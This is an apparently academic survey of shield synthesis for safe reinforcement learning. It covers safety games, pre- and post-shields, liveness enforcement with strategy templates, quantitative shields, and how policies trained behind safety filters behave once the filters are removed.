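Alshiekh and colleagues report shield limits of 93 litres for opening the valve and 4 for closing it, which are the limits for Open-1 and Closed-1. The three seconds of inflow after the valve opens can add 6 litres. From 93 the level can reach 99, which is safe, but from 94 it can reach 100. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, during which the level can fall by 3 litres, from 4 to 1 or from 3 to 0.

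Changing the model changes these limits. If the designer knew only that the inflow was at most 3 litres a second, opening the valve could add 9 litres, and the shield would have to forbid opening it above 90. With the original flows and a 7-litre tank, the algorithm would discard every position. At a reading of 1 with the valve closed, keeping it closed could empty the tank, and opening it could add 6 litres and fill the tank. Opening the valve at a higher reading could also fill the tank, and waiting would let the environment drain it down to 1. The specification would therefore be unrealizable, and no shield would exist. A shield does exist for an 8-litre tank, because the controller can wait until the reading is 1 and then open the valve.

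A faster version avoids recomputing the whole set in every round by storing, for each position and label, the number of actions that still lead into the set. When it discards a position, it lowers the counts for the positions that lead there and discards any position with a count that has reached zero. It handles each edge of the game graph once, which gives the linear running time mentioned earlier.

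### From the winning region to a shield

In position g, after label l, a pre-shield's list of allowed actions is

allowed(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

In Closed-3, the tank's shield allows "open" at readings up to 93 and "stay closed" at readings of 2 or more. In Open-3, it allows "close" at readings of 4 or more and "stay open" at readings up to 97. Between these limits, the policy can choose either action. In the other four valve states, the only allowed action is to keep the current setting. After the policy chooses an action, the shield uses it to update its position.

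A post-shield outputs the policy's action if it is in allowed(g, l), and otherwise substitutes an action that is. It then updates its position using the action it output, not the one the policy proposed. If it used the proposed action, then whenever the policy proposed closing the valve and the shield kept it open, the shield would record the valve as closed and base later decisions on the wrong position.

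With only two valve settings, the shield has at most one substitute for an unsafe action. A robot that can move in four directions may have several safe moves, and the construction permits any fixed choice among them. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the designer of a post-shield can choose a fixed action, such as braking, or the safe action with the highest estimated return. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy submit a ranking of actions. If the robot ranks north first, then east, then south, and only south is safe, the shield executes south. It picks an action outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe.

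Whether a pre-shield or a post-shield is more convenient depends mostly on the learning algorithm. A pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while a post-shield works even with a finished policy that can't be modified.

### Why the shield is correct

The correctness theorem guarantees that every trace the environment, policy and shield produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof is by induction on the steps of the run.

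The initial position is in W, because otherwise synthesis would have reported that no shield exists. Suppose the current position is in W when a new label arrives. By the definition of W, at least one action leads back into W, so the list is not empty. The system executes an action from the list, so the next position is also in W. Every position the game reaches is therefore safe.

The proof that the specification automaton never enters Error assumes that the environment stays within the model. Otherwise, a position could count as safe only because the labels had contradicted the model. The labels must also be correct, because a wrongly labelled trace can satisfy the specification while the tank overflows. Finally, the valve must carry out the shield's commands. If it jams open, the actions in the shield's record no longer match those that took place.

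The proof assumes nothing about the policy except that it picks an action, so the theorem holds regardless of the policy's weights or training. It applies to an untrained network and even to one deliberately trained to flood the building.

### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

A shield that always kept the valve in one safe pattern would also be correct, but it would leave the policy nothing to learn. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, minimal interference. The shield blocks an action after a given history only if, in some environment consistent with that history and the model, taking the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the policy does afterwards.

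The proof constructs such an environment. At each step, the environment picks uniformly at random among the continuations that the model allows. The blocked action leads to a position outside W, from which the environment player in the game has a strategy that forces an error in finitely many rounds using only allowed labels. The random environment has a positive probability of picking the same labels. This step relies on the specification being a safety specification, because if a violation took infinitely many rounds, the probability of matching the strategy throughout could be zero.

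If the policy closed the tank's valve at a reading of 3, each of the next three readings would be one lower with probability 1/2, so the tank would reach 0 with probability 1/8. Reopening the valve early would not help, because that would break the valve rule. If the policy opened the valve at 94, each of the next three readings would be two higher with probability 1/3, so the tank would fill with probability 1/27.

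The proof also requires a model without dead ends, which are states that the model allows but from which every continuation eventually contradicts the model. No real run can pass through a dead end, so a shield computed from a model that has them might block an action because of a run that cannot happen. The designer can remove dead ends before building the game.

"Minimal" here means minimal relative to the model. If the real tank never loses more than half a litre a second, closing the valve at 3 litres is harmless, since at least 1.5 litres remain when the controller can open it again. The shield still blocks the action because the model allows a loss of one litre a second. The theorem shows only that neither the model nor the history rules out that rate.

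### Why there is one largest list

Every safety game has a single least restrictive shield, which allows every action that stays in the winning region. *Permissive strategies*, by Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, proves this for strategies that may allow several actions at once. It calls one strategy larger than another if it allows every play that the other allows, and shows that every safety game has a largest winning strategy. So if two shields each allow something that the other forbids, a third shield can safely allow both.

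No winning strategy can allow more, because once play leaves the winning region, the environment can force an error. The shield can allow all of these actions, because any play that never leaves the region is safe, whichever of them are chosen along the way. This strategy is also memoryless, so the shield can look up the allowed actions for the current state in a table.

Bernet and colleagues also prove a converse, that a game with a largest winning strategy is essentially a safety game. For example, if a robot can recharge at any step and must eventually do so, it can wait any finite number of steps first and still satisfy the specification. But a strategy that allowed every finite wait would allow waiting at every step, and so would let the robot wait forever. No winning strategy therefore contains all the others, and any shield for this rule has to block some harmless behaviour.

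### How the 2015 shields differ

In 2015, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for arbitrary hardware circuits. These shields also come from a safety game, but the game has no environment model. The difficulty is returning control to the circuit quickly after a correction.

In the traffic-light example, both lights must be red for at least one step between green for the farm road and green for the highway. A faulty controller skips that step. The shield could correct the output to red for both roads or keep the farm road green. If it chooses red for both, the controller's next output, green for the highway, is legal and needs no correction. If it keeps the farm road green, it has to correct the next output too.

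Bloem and colleagues call a shield k-stabilizing if, after a mistake by the circuit, it deviates from the circuit's outputs for at most k consecutive steps, including the step of the mistake. If the circuit makes another mistake during this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the specification but no longer limits how often it deviates. Synthesis starts with k = 1 and increases it until the game has a winning strategy.

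After the circuit makes a mistake, it is unclear which legal output it should have produced, and therefore which state of the specification automaton monitoring should continue from. The construction tracks all the candidate states and drops those that later outputs rule out. This makes the size of the game exponential in the number of specification states. The traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second to compute and uses 41 logic gates and 5 one-bit memory cells. For a bus arbiter, which decides which component of a chip may use a shared connection, computing the shield exceeded a one-hour limit for three of the nine rule sets, including one whose automaton had only 12 states.

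For some realizable specifications, no shield can guarantee recovery within a fixed number of steps k. In one published example, a circuit with two output bits must either output 10 forever or keep the first bit at 0 forever. If it begins with 11, the shield has to commit to one of these patterns. The circuit can then follow the other one, so the shield has to keep correcting it forever after a single mistake. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) added a second type, admissible shields, which guarantee no fixed recovery time but are designed to work with the circuit to recover as soon as possible.

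The shields for reinforcement learning have no recovery period. If a policy tries to close the valve every second at a reading of 3, the shield overrules it every second, without limit. Minimal interference restricts which actions the shield may block, but not how many times it intervenes. The policy does, however, choose its next action from the state that the correction produced, whereas a circuit may continue as though its original output had gone through. In the arbiter example, the shield blocked the start of a data transfer, and the arbiter then waited for the nonexistent transfer to finish before it and the shield were synchronized again.

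### Why a shield can be much smaller than the task

The tank's environment model contains no heater. Energy consumption determines which policy is best, but it doesn't affect whether the tank overflows, so the game has 602 states however complicated the heater is. The learned controller is not part of the game either. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) write that shield synthesis treats the controller as a black box, and synthesis takes the same time for a network with a thousand weights as for one with a billion.

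The gap can be much wider when the policy works from images. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the policy of Alshiekh and colleagues received pictures of the screen. The shield had to ensure that the submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out, and that it did not surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. It needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers, which the experimenters read directly from the simulator. In another of their experiments, a simulated car drove around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. Eight sensors each reported whether a wall was within 60 pixels, which gives at most 2⁸ = 256 labels, and synthesis took two seconds.

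The shield needs only one working state if the specification restricts each label separately ("the robot is never in a wall") and the last label determines the state of the environment model. The shield is then a table of the allowed actions for each label.

A designer can leave a feature out of the model only if the model still allows everything that the feature could cause. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest that a delivery drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the location of the target. If the parcel's weight affects how quickly the drone can stop, the designer can still leave it out, but the model must then allow the longest stopping distance for every parcel, and the shield will keep a lightly loaded drone further from buildings than necessary.

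Each feature that matters for safety multiplies the number of states. If a drone can be in any of 10,000 grid cells, adding a second drone that it must not hit gives 100 million combinations of positions, and a third gives a trillion. Koenighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, which would cover two such drones but not three. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* stores every state explicitly and is so far limited to small state spaces.

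## Which specifications a shield can enforce: memory, deadlines and liveness

The theory of enforcement began with monitors much weaker than a shield. The monitors Schneider studied observe a program's steps and can terminate it, but they have no information about what it would do next. They can enforce only safety properties, for two reasons. A monitor has to act after finitely many steps, so every run it rejects must have a finite prefix that justifies the rejection. It also cannot let a program pass through an unacceptable situation that later steps might correct, because the program might stop there. For example, such a monitor can prevent an online shop from doing anything between taking a payment and delivering the goods, but it cannot make the shop deliver.

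Terminating a program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. Any violation is detectable when the time runs out, but terminating the program cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, termination works, because a terminated program takes no more steps.

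Most physical systems, like the clock, keep going when their controller stops. A car keeps rolling, for example, so a shield has to output an action at every step. Schneider also points out that a monitor which must always continue with a substitute step can enforce fewer policies than one that may halt. The shield makes up for this by using its environment model to plan ahead. Suppose two users share a machine, no job takes longer than 20 seconds, and nobody may wait more than 60 seconds. A shield can meet this limit by refusing to start one user's next job once the other has waited more than 40 seconds.

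In the cruise-control example of Sarwar and colleagues, the enforcer also acts well before a violation. Without it, a faulty controller kept ordering a car to accelerate until it came within 10 metres of the car in front, which the specification forbids. When placed between the controller and the car, the enforcer delayed the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds. It blocked another at 9 seconds, when the gap was still 79 metres, and inserted a command to slow down less than two seconds later.

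### Detecting a violation and preventing it

A specification may be impossible for any controller to enforce even if a monitor can detect every violation. Conversely, a controller may be able to prevent violations that no monitor could detect. To prevent violations, a shield may also have to block harmless behaviour.

| Specification | Does every violation show after finitely many steps? | Can a controller prevent violations? | Is there a least restrictive shield? |
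|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-litre tank never overflows or runs dry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The output now equals the input at the next step | Yes | No | No shield exists |
| The robot recharges again and again | No | Yes | No |
| Visitors keep arriving at the door | No | No | No shield exists |

A shield could enforce the robot's specification by driving the robot to the charger every ten steps. Such a shield is correct, but it interferes with the controller more than necessary. The hard part of enforcing liveness is finding a shield that interferes less.

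### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Within safety, a more demanding specification mostly costs memory. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) worked out how much for limits on rates of change, in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked and doomed if it is moving fast, so its position alone does not determine whether it is safe. If sₜ is the position at step t and each step lasts one unit of time, then

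speed = sₜ − sₜ₋₁

acceleration = sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂

jerk = sₜ − 3sₜ₋₁ + 3sₜ₋₂ − sₜ₋₃.

Each line is the difference between two consecutive values of the line before. A specification has order k if the k-th difference is the highest it restricts, so a speed limit has order 1 and a jerk limit has order 3. A specification of order k is a condition on k + 1 consecutive states. Any such condition can also be written as limits on differences up to order k, because the k + 1 states can be calculated from the position and its first k differences, and vice versa. The valve rule applies to four consecutive steps, so it has order 3 if the state includes the valve's setting.

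To synthesize a shield, one can build a game in which each position is a list of the last k + 1 states. Some lists are unsafe under the specification, so the algorithm for ordinary safety games applies. Cano and colleagues prove that the shield needs only the last k states, including the current one, because the state that follows its action completes the list. To enforce a speed limit, the shield therefore needs only the current position.

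Suppose a car drives along a straight road towards a wall at position 100. It never reverses, it moves exactly as commanded, its acceleration must stay between −2 and 2, and its jerk between −1 and 1. If its last three positions were 78, 84 and 90, its speed is 6 and its acceleration is 0. If it brakes as hard as permitted, its speed falls to 5, 3, 1 and then 0, and it stops at 99. If the positions were 79, 84 and 90, its speed is also 6 but its acceleration is 1. The jerk limit prevents the acceleration from falling below 0 at the next step, so the car's next two positions are at least 96 and 101, and it hits the wall.

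A shield that stores only the last two positions cannot distinguish these cases, because those positions are 84 and 90 in both. Without the jerk limit, two positions would be enough. The car could slow from 6 to 4, 2 and 0, and even from position 93 it would stop at 99.

This example shows that the least restrictive shield needs three positions, but a shield with two could still keep the car safe by never letting it reach speed 6 at position 90. Cano and colleagues prove that less memory can make safety impossible by constructing a game in which restricting the controller further does not help. The environment picks 0 or 1, the play passes through k − 1 cells that are the same in either case, and the controller must then output the number that the environment picked. The last k states include this number, but a controller that remembers only the last k − 1 has no record of it, so the environment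 could have picked the other number whatever the controller outputs. Remembering k states is always enough for a specification of order k, and this construction shows that, for every k from 2 upwards, some specifications need all k.

Synthesis takes time proportional to at most |S|ᵏ⁺¹ · |A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A jerk limit depends on four consecutive positions (k = 3), so with 100 positions there are 100 million combinations of states for each action. Most of these can never occur. If the car can reach at most B positions in one step, the bound falls to |S| · Bᵏ · |A|, which gives 34,300 combinations per action for B = 7.

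Cano and colleagues save more time by solving the limits in order, from position to speed, acceleration and jerk. At each level they discard every combination that already loses at the level below, and the resulting shield is the same. For a vehicle on a grid of about 470 by 120 cells, with limits up to the fourth difference, this took 19 seconds on a laptop. Solving all the limits at once took 48 seconds, and the simple construction with k + 1 states exceeded the 60-second cutoff. The saving depends on the limits. On a slightly larger grid with looser limits, the lower levels ruled out nothing, and all three methods timed out.

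### Why liveness has no least restrictive shield

Enforcing a deadline also requires memory. "The robot recharges at least once every 50 steps" is a safety specification, and its shield has to count the steps since the last charge. If the robot can always reach the charger within ten steps, the shield can let it act freely for the first 40 and steer it only if it has not started toward the charger by then. For this deadline, the safety game gives the least restrictive shield.

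A shield with a 51-step deadline for recharging allows everything that a 50-step deadline allows, plus one more step of delay, and each longer deadline allows still more. All these shields enforce "the robot recharges again and again", so none of them is the least restrictive. A shield that allowed everything that at least one of these deadlines allows would let the robot postpone recharging forever, as in the earlier example from Bernet and colleagues.

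Koenighofer and colleagues point out that any intervention a shield makes to enforce liveness may be premature, because the policy might have satisfied the specification by itself later. The minimal-interference theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only safety specifications.

One way out is to assume that the policy chooses at random a small fraction of the time, as many learning algorithms make it do, so that it tries every available action sooner or later. Koenighofer and colleagues note that the shield then only has to keep the robot out of situations from which it can no longer satisfy the specification, such as having too little charge to reach the charger. The random choices eventually take the robot to the charger, but this can be extremely slow. Suppose the charger is five moves away, the policy picks each of these moves with probability 0.01, and any other move takes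 the robot back to where it started. On average, one attempt in ten billion succeeds. If the designer switches off the random choices after training, the robot is no longer guaranteed to reach the charger at all.

### Strategy templates

A table of allowed actions cannot express "you may postpone this, but not forever". Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) therefore add conditions about the infinite future to the table, in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*. Their strategy template stores three kinds of restriction on the system's moves:

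- The system must never make an unsafe move.
- It may make a co-live move only finitely many times.
- A live-group is a set of moves. If the system keeps returning to states where moves in the group begin, it must make moves from the group infinitely often.

Every strategy that obeys the template wins the game. For a safety specification, the template only forbids unsafe moves and is equivalent to the least restrictive shield.

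The earlier robot must visit both the charger and the depot infinitely often, so its template has two live-groups, one containing the move from the hall to the charger and the other containing the move to the depot. The robot may visit the depot any finite number of times before it next recharges, so the template covers infinitely many strategies. Computing the template takes no longer in the worst case than computing a single strategy.

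Templates also make it easier to change a specification. If the robot could use either of two chargers, both moves would be in one live-group, and if one charger broke down, the robot could go to the other without anyone solving the game again. To add a requirement, one can usually compute its template separately and impose both sets of restrictions. Sometimes the two conflict, as when a move required by one template is unsafe in the other, and the algorithm then has to recompute part of the result. The algorithm can miss a solution that exists, but it found the complete winning region in all 1,400 games on which Anand and colleagues tested it, each with several requirements.

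A template does not specify when the system should make a move from a live-group. This is harmless for a designer who wants to pick one strategy, but a shield must decide at every step whether to overrule the policy.

### How STARs decide when to intervene

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, turn a template into a post-shield that presses harder the longer the policy postpones. The name stands for "Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields". The shield works on policies that assign a probability to each action, and it adjusts these probabilities before the system draws an action. If the policy gives action a the probability p(a), the shield first replaces it by

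- 0, if a is unsafe;
- p(a) − γ · n, if a is co-live, where n is the number of times the system has already taken it;
- p(a) + γ · m, if a belongs to a live-group, where m is the number of visits to the group's starting states since the system last took an action from the group.

The enforcement parameter γ sets how strong the pressure is, and an operator can change it while the system runs. The shield then sets any negative values to 0, rescales the rest to add up to 1, removes every action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again.

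Suppose the robot's policy in the hall chooses the depot with probability 0.98 and the charger with probability 0.02. Without a shield, the robot has an 82% chance of not having recharged after ten visits to the hall. If the shield enforces visits to the charger with γ = 0.01 and θ = 0.01, that chance falls to 53%, and with γ = 0.1 it falls to about 2%. The threshold θ guarantees that the robot eventually recharges. With γ = 0.1, after 970 visits to the hall without a charge, the probability of choosing the depot has dropped to 0.01, so the shield removes the depot as an option and the robot must go to the charger.

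Anand and colleagues prove that a policy shielded in this way satisfies the specification from every state in the winning region. Their result on interference is weaker than the one for safety shields. For any history length and any margin, one can choose γ and θ so that shielding lowers the probability of each history of that length by at most that margin, provided that the history can still lead to a run that satisfies the specification. No single choice works for all lengths, because the shield must eventually overrule a policy that keeps postponing what the specification requires.

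### What liveness costs in reward

If the policy maximizes a discounted return and the system can satisfy the specification from every state, then some choice of γ and θ keeps the shielded policy's return within any given margin of the optimum. Late steps contribute little to a discounted return, and a small γ leaves the early steps almost unchanged.

Because an average over the whole infinite run does not favour early steps, the proof for average reward instead requires every state to be reachable from every other, so that the robot can return to collecting reward after each visit to the charger. If a trip takes ten steps without reward and happens once in 1,000 steps, the average falls by about 1%, and rarer trips bring the loss as close to zero as one likes. If the charger were behind a one-way door, no value of γ would help. The result covers goals of the form "visit this region infinitely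 often". For other omega-regular specifications, Anand and colleagues add a condition on the colours of the parity game.

The reward stays high because the visits become rare, which limits the result's practical value. A guarantee of recharging infinitely often does not help a robot whose battery lasts 50 steps, and the firm limit of 970 visits in the example comes far too late. Such a robot needs the 50-step deadline in its safety specification. Liveness suits goals for which any finite delay is acceptable, such as patrolling every room.

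Anand and colleagues tested the trade-off in FactoryBot, a set of 383 randomly generated grid worlds between 5 and 13 cells wide. They trained a policy on each grid for average reward alone, then used the STARs shield to make the robot keep visiting a target region, and measured visits and reward over 100,000 steps. They compared the shield with randomly perturbing the policy's probabilities, which also guarantees endless visits with probability 1 if the robot can get from anywhere to anywhere. At similar levels of reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often. Under the perturbed policy, visits stayed very infrequent because the robot wandered around the grid and reached the target by chance. Raising γ increased the visits and reduced the reward, most steeply where the target was far from the rewarding cells.

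Random wandering is a weak baseline, so the experiment shows that directing the robot helps but gives little evidence of how STARs compare with other methods for liveness. Anand and colleagues could not run the closest earlier shields because the tools were not accessible. They also tested their shield on a simulated lunar lander. Its policy had learned to touch down safely anywhere, and the shield directed it to the landing pad.

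### Why liveness needs a more accurate graph

Computing the template requires the graph of possible transitions, but not their probabilities, the rewards or the policy. If the graph includes transitions that never happen, a safety shield only becomes more cautious, but a liveness guarantee can fail.

Suppose the graph allows a robot to move from the hall to the charger through a door that is locked. The shield will keep raising the probability of that move, and the robot will keep driving at the door. An error about the environment can also leave the robot stuck. One version of STARs treats random events as moves by an opponent, and another relies on every possible event happening eventually. If the graph wrongly includes the arrival of a lift, the second version may let the robot wait for it forever. No finite wait would reveal the mistake, since the lift might still come. Anand and colleagues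 write that an abstraction used in place of the exact graph would have to err on the side of including too much for safety and too little for liveness, and they leave this challenge to future work.

### Putting a price on interference

Instead of gradually increasing the pressure, a designer can put a cost on both interference and bad behaviour and compute the shield that minimizes the total. Koenighofer and colleagues mention such quantitative shields as a possible answer to the question of when to intervene. Synthesis treats the choice as a game between the shield and the controller, with the environment's moves drawn at random from known probabilities. The shield minimizes the long-run average of

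λ · (cost of interference) + (1 − λ) · (cost of behaviour)

against the worst possible controller, where the designer picks λ between 0 and 1. The best strategy needs no memory beyond the state of the game, so the finished shield is a lookup table.

Suppose a learned controller at a junction always gives the main road a green light. One car joins the side-road queue at each step, and one green light clears the queue. Each override adds a penalty of 1, weighted by λ, and each step adds a penalty equal to the number of cars waiting on the side road, weighted by 1 − λ. A shield that intervenes every n steps then has an average penalty per step of λ/n + (1 − λ)(n + 1)/2. For λ = 0.9, this is lowest at n = 4, so the side road gets a green light every fourth step.

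A finite model must cap the number of cars it counts. If the cap is six, a shield that never intervenes has an average cost of 6(1 − λ), which is 0.06 for λ = 0.99. Intervening on any regular schedule has a higher average cost, so minimizing cost can leave cars on the side road waiting forever. It enforces liveness only if the designer assigns a high enough cost to endless waiting. But a quantitative shield can keep average queues short, which an omega-regular specification cannot require.

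The earlier quantitative shields also fix the weighting in advance. Anand and colleagues list this as a difference from STARs, and add that those shields neither use the policy's action probabilities nor adapt when the specification or the graph changes. Synthesizing a quantitative shield requires solving a stochastic mean payoff game. Strategy iteration, which repeatedly improves an initial strategy, can take exponential time in the worst case but usually ends after a few rounds.

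*Quantitative Strategy Templates* (2025) extends templates to mean payoff and to energy objectives, in which the running total of gains and losses must never fall below zero. It labels individual moves with the energy gains and losses that the objective requires. For a robot whose battery drains at different rates on different routes, an energy objective describes the requirement more directly than "recharge infinitely often" or a fixed number of steps.

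## What a policy learns behind a shield

The correctness theorem for safety shields holds for every policy, so a shielded run without violations is no evidence that the policy has learned to avoid them. Suppose a policy for the water tank always proposes "open". The shield lets the level rise to 98 or 99 litres, closes the valve, and overrules the policy until the reading has fallen to 93. The level then moves between about 93 and 99 for as long as people draw water, and the controller appears competent. Without the shield, the same policy would leave the valve open until the tank overflowed. Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, calls this the "filter-masking problem".

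### The shield as part of the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues analyse training by combining the shield and the environment into a new MDP. Its states are pairs (s, g), where s is a state of the original MDP and g is the shield's position in the safety game. With a pre-shield, the new MDP simply lacks the forbidden actions. With a post-shield, every action remains available, but proposing action a has the effect of a*, the action that the shield executes:

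P′((s, g), a, (s′, g′)) = P(s, a*, s′) if g′ = δ(g, l, a*), and 0 otherwise.

Here P gives the original transition probabilities and l is the label of s.

The result is an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one. Q-learning, for example, estimates the expected return for each pair of state and action, called a Q-value. If it stores these estimates in a table, uses suitable step sizes and keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates converge to the true values. Algorithms that use neural networks generally have no such guarantee, so for them the argument shows only that the shielded problem is still an ordinary MDP.

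The learner must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, although the safety proof doesn't require this. Suppose the tank's policy receives only the water level and the valve setting. At 50 litres with the valve open, proposing "close" closes the valve in Open-3 but does nothing in Open-1 or Open-2. The result depends on when the valve opened, which the policy can't observe, so the learner no longer faces an MDP. Adding the number of seconds since the valve last changed to the policy's input solves the problem. A robot that only has to avoid walls needs no extra input, because its shield has a single working state.

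The shield must also follow a fixed rule for replacing actions throughout training. The rule may pick the replacement at random, with fixed probabilities for each combination of state, shield position and proposed action. Substituting the safe action with the highest Q-value, as the post-shields in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* can, breaks this condition because Q-values change as the learner trains. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also breaks it, by continuously adapting the shield itself to newly collected data. If the changes eventually stop, the convergence argument applies from that point on.

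Convergence alone does not guarantee a good policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies safety filters, which correct actions as a post-shield does but work directly on the system's real, often continuous, states. It proves that, under certain conditions, a policy that is optimal in the combined MDP and runs through the same filter earns as much as the best policy that never violates safety. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so each safe policy earns the same return in the combined MDP as in the original one. Whatever policy runs behind the filter, the actions that reach the environment are safe, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy.

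This result holds only if every action the filter blocks could actually make a violation unavoidable. A shield computed from a conservative model also blocks some harmless actions, such as closing the valve at 3 litres in the earlier example of a slowly draining tank. If the best safe policy uses those actions, training behind the shield cannot produce it.

### Credit for an overridden action

When a post-shield replaces an action, the learner can credit the executed action with the reward that followed. The proposed action needs an update too. Without one, a Q-value that started too high would never fall, and the learner could keep proposing the same unsafe action forever. Alshiekh and colleagues describe giving the proposed action either the reward of its replacement or a penalty.

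If a proposed action receives the reward of the action that replaces it, the policy can't learn to distinguish the two. Suppose the tank's reading is 95 and the valve has been closed for a long time, so the shield only allows it to stay closed. Whether the policy proposes "open" or "closed", the valve stays closed, the reward is the same and the tank moves to the same next state. Both proposals therefore have the same Q-value in the combined MDP. If "closed" is optimal, so is "open", and a policy that breaks ties at random will propose opening the valve half the time. This is harmless while the shield is on, but the rewards don't train the policy to prefer the safe action.

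Penalizing the policy when the shield replaces its action breaks the tie between proposing an unsafe action and proposing its replacement. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the proposed action and the executed one. Any positive penalty is enough in principle, because the policy could have proposed the replacement itself and got the same outcome without the penalty. Unlike the delivery drone's shortcut in the first section, an unsafe proposal behind a shield brings no gain that could outweigh the penalty, because the unsafe action never happens.

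This argument applies to an exactly optimal policy, which a trained network rarely is. The tank's shield allows opening the valve at 93 litres and forbids it at 94, but a network that treats similar levels similarly may well propose opening it at both. It may also have seen too few rare situations for the penalty to affect its choices there. The penalty can also be too small. If the learner records a fixed −1 in place of the actual reward, and every safe action uses 5 units of energy for a reward of −5, the unsafe proposal scores higher.

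Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude that the shield must remain active after training under either option. Pre-shields avoid the question of credit, but they must also remain active. The learner never executes a forbidden action, so it learns nothing about what that action would do, and its preferences among forbidden actions remain largely accidental.

### Running the policy without its shield

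In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a policy loses its safety filter after training. Their simulated robot had to reach a goal in a two-dimensional world without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter was a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach the nearest obstacle and changes the proposed velocity as little as possible. They trained some policies behind this filter, some with a penalty for proposals that the filter would correct, and some with both. They tested the policies in 1,000 random worlds.

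| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

With the filter on, the policy trained without the penalty looked as good as the one trained with it, but once the filter was off, it did worse than a policy that had never had any protection. A likely reason is that the unprotected policy hit obstacles during training and lost reward for it, while the filtered one did not.

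The penalty accounts for nearly all the safety that remained. Adding the filter during training raised success by only 0.8 percentage points over the penalty alone, too small a difference to mean much in 1,000 tests, although the gap grew to 4.1 points under random disturbances to the robot's motion. Even the best policy failed about seven times as often without its filter as with it. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot this way, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. They removed the filter because noisy estimates of the robot's state make such filters hard to run on real hardware. The trained policy is safer than one from ordinary training, but it has no safety guarantee.

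The opposite mismatch, adding a filter to a policy that trained without one, can reduce performance. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated four-legged robots play a game in which an attacker tries to reach a line and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. A policy trained without a filter, in episodes that ended at the first violation, won 68% of its games without a filter and 46% with one. A policy trained behind the same filter won 77.5%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to policies trained without the filter repeatedly proposing unsafe actions in some states, so that the filter intervenes often and disrupts their play. The filter did not guarantee safety, because it was a neural network, and about 12% of the filter-trained policy's games still included a violation.

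Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a similar problem called chattering, in which a controller keeps pushing towards a limit and the filter keeps pushing it back. In their experiments with a small quadrotor, a controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on. Training with the filter and a penalty for corrections made the flight smoother.

A designer can estimate how much a policy relies on its shield without switching the shield off. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the probability that the policy's proposal falls outside the allowed set, averaged over the states that the shielded system visits. The tank policy that always proposes "open" would have a high intervention rate even though it has no recorded violations. For a pre-shield, the designer has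 to check what the policy would choose if every action were available.

A low intervention rate does not make it safe to remove the shield. At one intervention per 1,000 steps, a run of 10,000 steps contains ten on average. The rate also covers only states visited with the shield on. Once an unshielded policy takes a forbidden action, it may enter states outside the winning region, where it has never trained and may choose worse actions than one would expect from the rate.

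Wang's simulated heating systems show how large that effect can be. One neural controller was trained to minimize the energy use predicted by a learned model. With a runtime guard that kept its commands close to those in the logged data, the controller used an average of 586 kWh. Without the guard, it chose combinations of settings for which the energy model's predictions were badly wrong, and its simulated energy use reached 2.6 million kWh.

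### Training with and without a shield

The main shielded-training experiments since 2018 used simulations whose rules were available to the designer. Alshiekh and colleagues built their grid-world shields from precise models of the environments, and their Seaquest shield read the simulator's internal state. In the 2026 MiniGrid toolchain, a program generates the shield's model from the environment's definition. If the model is correct, the theorem guarantees that there will be no violations. Finding none therefore checks the software, but it is not evidence that anyone could write a correct model of a real street or airspace.

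These experiments can measure how shielding affects learning, but the comparison is uneven. The shielded learner benefits from a model of the dangers, while the unshielded one has to discover them by trial and error.

In the smaller of the two 2018 grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In the larger one, it had to avoid an opponent circling the centre. The robot used tabular Q-learning. Shielded learners never broke the safety rules and tended to learn faster, partly because each override gave them at least two Q-values to update instead of one. An unshielded learner with large penalties for violations never reached the best reward in the smaller world.

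In the larger world, the only learner that found the optimal path submitted a ranking of three actions at each step and was not punished when the shield overrode its proposals. Learners that submitted a single action, or were punished, found worse paths. The result comes from only one world, and a small one, but it suggests that a punishment meant to make the policy less dependent on its shield can lower the reward the policy earns.

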